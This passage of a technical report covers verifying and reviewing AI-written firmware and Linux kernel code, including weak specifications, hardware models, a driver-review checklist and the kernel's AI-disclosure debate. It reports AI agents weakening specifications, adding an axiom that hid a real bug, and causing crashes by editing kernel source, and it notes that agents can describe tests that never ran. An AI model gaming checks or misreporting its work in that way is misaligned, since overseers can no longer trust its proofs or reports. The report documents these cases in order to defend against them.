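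- The survey *ESBMC* (2026) describes a check of 112,000 C programs from seven models. Most contained at least one violation that ESBMC could demonstrate. These were general programs, and current models write better code.
- *Formally Verified Code Synthesis for Structured Data Translation* (2026) had models write functions that convert data between medical devices, together with a proof assistant's check of each one. On average 37% of the functions passed, and the first correct one took about ten minutes and 18 cents.
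- Sevenhuijsen, Patil and colleagues combine model-written C for cars with formal verification, in work that *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) cites.

A low pass rate matters less here than in a benchmark of untested code because, if the specification is right, the team can discard the failed attempts and keep the one that passed.

### Specifications that bad code can satisfy

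The ring buffer's proof shows only that two indexes stay in range. This version of `put` would pass it as well:

```c
int put(uint8_t byte) { return 0; }   /* drops every byte */
```

Two more assertions describe what `put` is for:

```c
uint8_t slot = head;
int stored = put(byte);
__CPROVER_assert(stored == ((slot + 1) % SIZE != tail), "refuses only when full");
__CPROVER_assert(!stored || buf[slot] == byte, "stores the byte");
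```

Mutation testing works on specifications as well as on tests. Each deliberate fault below should make the proof fail:

| Deliberate fault | Range check alone | With the two new assertions |
|---|---|---|
| `put` drops every byte | Passes | Fails |
| `put` ignores a full buffer | Passes | Fails |
| `put` writes to `buf[tail]` | Passes | Fails |
| `get` always returns `buf[0]` | Passes | Passes |

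The last row shows that `get` needs an assertion of its own.

Researchers have automated this test for Dafny, a language with built-in contracts. In *MutDafny*, Amaral and Mendes (2025) introduced faults into 794 real programs and examined some of the altered programs that still passed. They found five weak specifications, one for every 241 lines of code they inspected. *DafnyCert* (2026) also looks for an input on which the original and altered programs give different results. Finding one proves that the specification allows both. *SpecRL* (2026) has a model propose plausible wrong answers, such as values that are off by one, and counts how many the specification rejects.

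Some specifications are simply wrong. Kolyakov and colleagues found errors in 35 harnesses from ten projects, most of them probably written by people. One had this form, which could just as well appear in a check of the heater's two-byte sensor reading:

```c
assert((hi << 8) | lo == raw);
```

C evaluates `lo == raw` first, so the assertion holds whenever `hi` is not zero, whatever `raw` contains. This error type and two others affected 21 harnesses, all of which passed.

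A model trying to finish a proof may also weaken the statement it is meant to prove. Early in the xv6 project, agents changed specifications to make proofs easier. One agent could not prove a function correct, so it changed the kernel's code and added an axiom, a statement that the proof assistant accepts without proof, which hid a real bug. The theorem about recovery from power cuts turned out to be empty because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the disk. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether the work was finished.

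Researchers have used several practical defences. Kaashoek and Zeldovich put specifications and proofs in separate files and had every build list the axioms its proofs used. Yang and colleagues ran a checker that stopped models from editing the task. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), one agent writes the specification and another writes the code, and an audit rejects code that merely calls the specification's own test.

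People still have to decide whether the statement being proved is the right one. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) directed agents that built a verified compiler and a chip design in five weeks, and reviewed statements but no proofs. For each result, the agents also wrote a simpler restatement, and the proof checker confirmed that it follows from the original. The restatement may therefore omit some detail, but it can't be stronger than what the agents proved.

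How much reading a proof saves depends on the property. The console theorem for xv6 has a proof of about 1.6 million lines that nobody needs to read. But people do need to read the description of correct console output, which is 1,591 lines, about a quarter as long as the kernel, and the model of the machine, which is longer still. A statement about the heater's cut-off could fit on half a page.

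Even a short, correct statement of a property can leave out something important. A heater that never heats satisfies "the heater is off above 60 °C". Similarly, the xv6 theorem limits what the system may print but doesn't require it to print anything. An ordinary test, such as checking that the heater warms up, covers this kind of omission well.

### When the chip differs from the model

A proof about a driver needs a model of the hardware. The most cautious model lets every register return any value at any time. A property proved this way holds for any chip, but harmless code may fail the check because the tool considers values that the real chip never returns. The engineer then adds restrictions, such as "the data register holds at most 32,767", and each one is an assumption that could be false.

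Vendors' register descriptions in SVD format can supply part of the hardware model, including register addresses, which registers are read-only, and which bits are cleared by writing a 1. They don't describe when the hardware sets a flag, so that has to come from the manual. A proof that the firmware writes bit 13 to `OUTCLR` also doesn't show that the heater turns off, because on a board with an inverting transistor between the pin and the heater, that write turns it on.

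Official models can be wrong too. Work on the xv6 proof exposed a fault in the official formal description of the RISC-V processor family, which the proof relies on. The description allowed one core to restore a memory mapping that another had just removed, and its maintainers agreed that this was an error.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich checked the rest of their model by running short test programs on an emulator, a real RISC-V board and a simulated processor design, then proving that the model allows every result they observed. The serial-port and disk tests ran only on the emulator, so the device models have been checked less than the processor model.

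A formal model can also reveal mistakes that an emulator hides. Developers had tested xv6 only in QEMU, which starts with a memory-management feature switched on. In the RISC-V specification, the feature is off at start-up, and xv6 never turned it on. The proof failed at that point, and xv6 could have failed on a chip that follows the specification.

### Compilers and assembly code

CBMC, Frama-C and Verus analyse source code, so their results depend on the compiler being correct. The original seL4 proof also assumed that the kernel's assembly and start-up code were correct. The seL4 project has since added proofs about the compiled binary, which *PROMISE* (2026) lists as part of its proof collection.

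CompCert removes most of this uncertainty for C. Its theorem treats each `volatile` access as visible behaviour that the compiler must preserve, so it covers the kind of error that all thirteen compilers made in Eide and Regehr's 2008 test. The theorem does not apply to source code that contains undefined behaviour, so the team needs to rule that out first.

The other option is to prove the binary itself correct, as the xv6 project did. The compiler can then transform the code in any way, as long as the result is correct. For example, GCC implemented division by 360 as a shift and a multiplication by a huge constant, and the proof had to show that this gives the right answer. However, any change to the source alters addresses and instructions throughout the binary, so the proofs need repair after each change. Few people would want to do this, but an agent did it within several hours each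 time.

None of these results limits execution time, which needs the separate analysis described earlier.

### Industrial use

The FreeRTOS libraries are the clearest public example in embedded software. The collection by Kolyakov and colleagues includes 485 CBMC proofs from seven FreeRTOS projects:

| Project | Proofs |
|---|---|
| Over-the-air updates | 121 |
| coreMQTT, a messaging client | 101 |
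| FreeRTOS-Plus-TCP, networking | 99 |
| Cellular modem interface | 63 |
| FreeRTOS kernel | 51 |
| corePKCS11, an interface for cryptography | 30 |
| coreMQTT-Agent, for messages from several tasks | 20 |

Most of the proofs deal with memory safety. They show that, within the harness's limits and assumptions, a function can't write past an array or follow an invalid pointer. They generally don't show that a message has the right content. Coverage is also incomplete, and across the 24 projects in the study, larger projects had proofs for a smaller share of their functions.

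The tool's settings also affect which errors it can catch. Projects usually kept the default checks and ignored many of the others. FreeRTOS used an older version of CBMC that lacks some of the newer default checks. CBMC also reports an overflow only when a write goes outside the whole object. If the heater kept a command buffer and the temperature limit in one structure, a long command could overwrite the limit and CBMC would not report it.

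According to the survey of ESBMC, companies have used the tool on firmware for car microcontrollers and on device drivers, but most of the details are confidential.

*From Rocq to Metal* (Bergeron and Gorna, 2026) describes a design from Ledger, a maker of devices that store cryptocurrency keys. The application is a single function that takes the current state and an event, such as a button press, and returns the new state and a list of actions. Engineers prove properties of this function in Rocq, and a small interpreter runs it on the chip. In a demonstration on a Ledger Flex, Bergeron and Gorna proved that the code that reads a transaction neither drops nor reorders any bytes before the device shows it for approval. The proofs do not cover the compiler, the interpreter or the code that operates the screen and buttons. The approach is also slower than an alternative that uses more memory,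 and can need up to ten times as many instructions.

The same structure would suit the heater. Its safety decision could be a function that takes the latest reading, the reading's age, the stop button and the current state, and returns "on" or "off". CBMC could then check every combination of these inputs at each build. An agent could write the harness, but a person should write or approve the assertions and assumptions and keep the agent from changing them. The few lines that carry out the decision by writing to a register would still need a test on the real board.

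## Reviewing AI-written low-level code

Suppose the team moves the heater to a small Linux computer and an agent writes the driver. The first function below runs when the driver loads, and the second when someone removes it:

```c
int heater_start(struct heater *h) {
    int err;
    writel(PIN13, h->regs + OUTSET);    /* heater on */
    err = request_irq(h->irq, stop_handler, 0, "stop", h);
    if (err) return err;
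    h->stopped = false;
    return 0;
}
void heater_remove(struct heater *h) {
    writel(PIN13, h->regs + OUTCLR);    /* heater off */
    kfree(h);                           /* release the memory */
    free_irq(h->irq, h);                /* disconnect the stop button */
}
```

`writel` writes to a register, and `request_irq` connects the stop button to its handler. The code compiles and works in an ordinary test, but it has four faults:

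- The heater comes on before the stop button works.
- If `request_irq` fails, the function returns and leaves the heater on.
- If someone presses stop just after `request_irq` finishes, the line that sets `stopped` to false erases the request.
- On removal, the driver frees memory that the handler can still use.

Each line does what its comment describes, so a reviewer used to web applications could easily approve this code. The faults come from the order of the lines. A safe `heater_start` switches the heater off and clears `stopped` before it connects the button. It leaves heating to the control code. A safe `heater_remove` calls `free_irq` before `kfree`, because `free_irq` waits for a running handler to finish.

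### An order of work for the reviewer

1. List the hardware that the patch can affect, including interrupts, DMA, build settings and task priorities. If any of it could keep the heater on, the patch needs the same checks as the cut-off, even if its title mentions only telemetry.
2. Compare every register write with the datasheet, the errata and the circuit diagram. Check the address, the bits, the order of writes and any side effects.
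3. List the data that interrupt handlers or DMA share with other code. For each item, ask what happens if the interrupt arrives between any two accesses, and how long the code keeps interrupts off.
4. Follow each object in memory from creation to release. Handlers, timers and DMA transfers must stop using it before the code frees it.
5. Follow each failure to its end. For every call that can fail, write down the state of pin 13 when the function returns.
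6. Check the outputs at power-on, reset, sleep, update and driver removal.
7. Look for missing code, such as a time limit, a range check or a second caller that needs the same change.

Register writes need a datasheet because some registers don't behave like variables. On many chips, software clears a status flag by writing a 1 to it:

```c
STATUS |= DONE;   /* meant to clear only DONE */
```

If `DONE` is bit 0 and a sensor-fault flag in bit 1 is also set, the processor reads 3 and writes 3 back, which clears both flags before any code has handled the fault. Writing `STATUS = DONE;` would clear only `DONE`.

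For kernel drivers, the reviewer also has to read beyond the patch. In *SoK: From Crash to Patch*, Bai, She and colleagues (2026) studied 6,946 fixed Linux bugs reported by the Syzbot testing service. In 10.3% of cases, the fix was in a different directory from the crash. At least 4.1% of the fixes repaired another fix in the same collection. In one of these cases, a developer had made the networking code hold on to an object that some connections never had. No test covered the rule about the object's lifetime, and nobody had written it in a form that a tool could check.

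A patch can edit the right file and still fail to fix the bug. Bai and colleagues tested several AI systems on 80 difficult kernel crashes. The systems could not build the kernel or reproduce the crashes. An agent based on Claude Fable 5 edited at least one correct file in 62% of cases, but fully fixed only 3 of the 80 bugs and partly fixed 19. The first human fix for each of these bugs had needed revision, so the success rate on ordinary bugs should be higher. The partial fixes are the greater danger in review because they look relevant. CoEvoBench's reviewers had the same problem with driver updates that compiled.

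### What the author should supply

A reviewer can't work out from the code which board the author used or what the author meant to happen. A short note with each patch can supply this:

```
Purpose:    switch the heater off if the sensor stops answering
Required:   off within 250 ms of the last valid reading
Sources:    sensor datasheet, register map; board diagram, revision C
Tested:     3 revision C boards, release build, 200 sensor
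            disconnections per board; current log attached
Not tested: supply dips; sensors from the second supplier
AI use:     agent wrote sensor.c; engineer wrote the fault tests
```

The code's stated purpose gives the reviewer an independent standard to judge it by. The reviewer also needs the board revision, because a different transistor circuit can reverse the polarity, and a list of untested conditions, which shows where to look most closely. The logs should come directly from the test equipment and identify the exact binary tested, because an agent can write a convincing account of a test that never ran. The reviewer should also repeat at least one of the failure tests.

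The person submitting the patch must be able to explain it and answer reviewers' questions without asking the model. If nobody on the team can say why a delay is 10 ms or why interrupts are off, the patch isn't ready for review.

### The Linux debate in 2025

Linux developers argued about AI-written patches on public mailing lists. In June 2025, Sasha Levin described at a conference how he had used a model to write a kernel patch. This surprised the maintainer who had accepted the patch. *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) recounts the dispute that followed.

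Some maintainers expected AI tools to create more work for them. David Hildenbrand worried about contributors who would answer his questions by asking a model. Al Viro called the tools "a force multiplier" for people who already sent in machine-generated patches they didn't understand. Kees Cook opposed a ban, which he thought nobody could enforce. Mark Brown expected people to use the tools regardless of the rules, so he saw some value in encouraging them to be open about it.

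Developers also disagreed about where to record AI use. Steve Rostedt thought a permanent label could reveal patterns in the bugs a particular tool introduced. Jakub Kicinski replied that the information mattered only during review, and that a label in the kernel's history was free advertising for the tool's maker.

There was more agreement about responsibility. Levin pointed out that people, not AI, send patches, and Viro wanted someone to be able to answer probing questions about every patch, whether a person or AI wrote it.

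### The rise and removal of the Assisted-by tag

Levin then wrote guidance based on what maintainers had agreed at their 2025 summit, according to his patch on the Linux kernel mailing list. The project merged the guidance on 6 January 2026. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*, only a person could add the "Signed-off-by" line, with which a contributor takes responsibility for a patch. The guidance also asked contributors to name the tool and the model in the "Assisted-by" tag.

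By July, some developers wanted to drop the tag. Layton (2026), in *Documentation*, proposed removing the requirement, while Christian Brauner suggested shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM". Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, put Brauner's version forward and noted that at least one maintainer was already deleting the tags before accepting patches.

Supporters of disclosure wanted it mainly to guide review. Greg Kroah-Hartman wrote on the Linux kernel mailing list that the disclosure tag was already useful for many patches in his parts of the kernel. Another developer on the list had no interest in statistics but said the tag helped decide how to review a patch. A model might have corrected the spelling in a comment or designed the whole locking scheme, and these need very different reviews.

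The tag didn't make that distinction. Hildenbrand complained on the list that the tag left him "clueless" about how the author had used a model, and that the author might have used one even if the tag was missing. Vlastimil Babka added that nobody could enforce the rule. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested a partial solution, which was to list the uses in the tag, such as "design, codegen, tests".

The project removed the tag from its guidance on 13 October 2026. *Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026) reports that about 10% of the changes in the 7.3 development cycle carried the tag, but that the developers noted actual use was "far more widespread". According to an LWN report quoted in LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, but they now expect to find this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. The post's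 main objection to removing the tag is that nobody will be able to tell later whether AI-written code caused a particular defect.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, has consistently opposed restrictions. In July he called AI a useful tool and wrote that Linux was "not one of those anti-AI projects", as Ferreira (2026) reported in *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*. In October he called a ban on AI "utterly stupid", according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). On this view, the quality of a patch doesn't depend on the tool that produced it, and the person who submits the patch is responsible for it.

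The two positions are compatible, because a reviewer can hold the author responsible and still want to know which parts the author understands least. A company can also keep records more easily than Linux can. Linux depends on thousands of outside contributors to declare their AI use, whereas a firmware team can have its agent's software log every session. If the team later discovered that a model had misread a datasheet, it could use the log to find related code.

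### Zephyr and QEMU

The Zephyr RTOS requires a Signed-off-by line from a person, as Linux does, and normally at least two approvals before a change is accepted. Zephyr is a Linux Foundation project, so the foundation's general guidance on AI applies to it. Under that guidance, as Corbet summarises it, contributors must check that the AI tool places no restrictions on the code and that the code contains no existing copyrighted material.

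These rules settle who is responsible and who owns the code, but a Zephyr reviewer still has to ask which boards the author used. One driver may serve many boards, and models have made more mistakes with Zephyr than with Arduino.

The emulator QEMU took a much stricter position and, as of August 2025, essentially banned AI-generated contributions. The ban avoids the copyright question, but it depends on contributors' honesty because reviewers can't reliably recognise AI-written code.

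### AI reviewers and their error rates

Human reviewers can't keep up with the number of patches. *Learning From Developers* (Lin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) found that 53% of a sample of 1,633 patches sent to the kernel's memory-management developers in 2024 received no review. One maintainer wrote 13.7% of all replies.

Google's Sashiko is an AI system that reads new kernel patches and emails its comments to the developers. In their March 2026 announcement, Sashiko's creators reported that it had found about 53% of 1,000 known bugs that human reviewers had missed. They estimated a false alarm rate of under 20%, based on a limited manual check.

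Even good detection leaves considerable risk. Suppose 10 of every 100 patches contain a serious bug and an AI reviewer catches 53% of them. About 5% of the patches it passes still contain one. That improvement is worthwhile for telemetry code but falls far short of justifying skipping human review of the cut-off. A team that skipped it would be relying on the AI reviewer's output for safety, and would have to consider whether the tool needs qualification.

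Other measurements are smaller and less favourable. Kernel developers share a collection of prompts that give AI reviewers background knowledge about each part of the kernel. *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the collection's published results for BPF, a system for running small programs inside the kernel, cover 48 review threads, and that 16 of the reviews were incorrect.

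Lin and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms by giving a model rules drawn from earlier reviews. Their system, FLINT, works in four steps:

1. It reads old email discussions and turns the reviewers' advice into rules, keeping a link to each source.
2. For a new patch, it selects the relevant rules and finds the definitions of the functions and data involved.
3. The model looks for violations and cites the rule behind each one.
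4. FLINT checks the whole set of patches and drops complaints that a later patch in the set resolves.

FLINT produced 1,029 rules from 177 discussions. One rule is that code that must always make progress should not get a new memory allocation that might fail, unless there is a fallback. Of 20 sampled FLINT reports, 7 (35%) were false alarms, compared with 11 of 20 (55%) from the same model without the rules. The difference could be due to chance because the samples are so small.

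FLINT scored higher than the plain model on locking and race bugs, but lower on buffer overflows and design mistakes. Its rules came mostly from old discussions about concurrency, so they probably drew the model's attention away from other faults. The test used only memory-management code, so it gives no error rate for drivers or microcontroller firmware. The method could still suit a firmware team, whose old review comments probably contain many rules about its boards that aren't documented elsewhere.

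Using several models is another way to filter out invented bugs. Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that kernel developers have funding from Meta to run more than one leading model on each patch. This should remove some random mistakes, but not those that the models share.

### Backing up an AI review with a working test

A maintainer who receives a written warning still has to check whether the bug is real. Wu and colleagues estimate that developers answer 21.2% of Sashiko's emails and confirm a bug in 9.3%. Most of the other 90.7% never got an answer, so they can't all be counted as false alarms.

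ReproCue tries to turn each warning into a program that triggers the bug. It first learned from 317 old kernel bugs that it had reproduced, noting the usual steps for each part of the kernel and how to recover when a step failed. For a new warning, one agent writes the test program, while another builds a suitable kernel and sets up an emulated computer with the necessary devices. The agents keep revising the program and the setup until the kernel crashes as described in the review or they reach a limit.

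In one case, a patch stopped two monitoring tasks and then freed the memory of both. Sashiko predicted that an error while stopping the first task would leave the second one running after its memory was freed, but its report didn't include a way to cause that error. ReproCue made a memory allocation fail inside the first task, which triggered the predicted fault.

ReproCue reproduced the reported bug for 49 of 100 recent Sashiko reviews, averaging about 21 cents and 73 minutes per review. An earlier AI system reproduced 10, and a conventional fuzzer aimed at the suspect code reproduced 9. Wu and colleagues sent the 49 programs that reproduced the bugs to the kernel's developers and received 35 replies, 34 of which confirmed the bug. The developers rejected the other program because it caused its crash only by brute force.

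The high confirmation rate partly reflects selection, because ReproCue sent only the warnings it had reproduced. It reproduced 5 of the 10 driver warnings, but a failed attempt doesn't show that a warning was wrong. Emulators lack many devices, and ReproCue looks for crashes, so it would miss a driver that left the heater on without crashing.

Reviewers also need to check the test program itself. Claude Code, using the same model as ReproCue but not its method, caused 24 crashes. It caused 8 of them by changing the kernel's source or using privileges that an ordinary program doesn't have, so those 8 crashes aren't evidence about the patch.

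A firmware team can ask its AI reviewer to back up each serious warning with a test that fails on the emulator or the board. For the lost stop request at the start of this section, the test would simulate a button press immediately after `request_irq` and check that the heater stays off. If the reviewer can't produce such a test, an engineer should still read the warning, since some races are very hard to trigger.

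### More fixes to old kernel code, with less recorded testing

AI tools are also finding more bugs in code that developers accepted years ago. Beale compared the number of fixes that old kernel code received in 2026 with the number expected for code of the same age. From July to September, code more than six months old received about three times as many fixes as it had a year earlier, after an adjustment for more complete record-keeping. Driver fixes rose from about 1,200 a quarter to 4,116.

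Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 collected and analysed all the data for this study, and Fable 5.2 wrote almost all of the text under Beale's direction. Two other AI models reviewed drafts. The kernel's history is public, so anyone can repeat the counts. The overall rise is too large for small errors in the method to explain, but the exact multiple is less certain.

The rise in bugs found in the kernel points to better detection rather than worse code, because it includes bugs in old code, which can't have declined in quality since it was written. For changes made between October 2015 and September 2016, the rate of fixes from April to September 2026 was about six times normal. The rate rose for code of every age in those months, and generally rose most for the oldest code. The one exception to this reasoning is that a recent change elsewhere in the kernel can expose an old mistake that used to be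 harmless.

The evidence that AI caused the improvement is circumstantial. Authors declared AI assistance in 30% of the July to September fixes to old code. People who had never contributed to the kernel before wrote 3,149 of them, up from 258 in the last quarter of 2025.

Review almost kept pace with the extra fixes, but testing did not:

| Fixes to code more than six months old | April–September 2025 | April–September 2026 |
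|---|---|---|
| All fixes | 4,498 | 13,562 |
| With recorded review | 2,451 (54%) | 6,601 (49%) |
| With recorded testing | 530 (11.8%) | 932 (6.9%) |
| Different reviewers | 785 | 1,188 |
| Review tags per reviewer | 4.2 | 7.2 |

Maintainers can review or test a patch without recording that they did, so the true shares are probably higher. The fall in recorded testing is more worrying for drivers than for most kernel code, because a reviewer can't tell from the source whether the device responds as the author expects.

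New changes other than fixes needed repairs at 1.1 to 1.2 times the normal rate, a small rise compared with that for old code. Security fixes made from May to August 2026 needed 2.5 corrections per 100 within 90 days, down from 4.4 in 2025. The recent fixes may be better, or developers may be too busy with old bugs to have found the mistakes yet. Beale expects data from 2027 to help decide between these explanations. The study doesn't compare AI-written changes with human-written ones, so it can't show which are more reliable.

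In its data, fixes of one or two lines made between 2014 and 2024 needed about 2 further fixes per 100 within two years, while fixes of 81 to 160 lines needed about 35. Splitting a large patch does not necessarily help, because the number of later fixes grows more slowly than patch size. If the same pattern held for the pieces, dividing one patch into ten equal parts would roughly double the expected number of later fixes. A reviewer should therefore ask an agent to split a patch when each part can be tested separately, such as a new sensor driver and a change to the cut-off, and not simply to meet a line limit.
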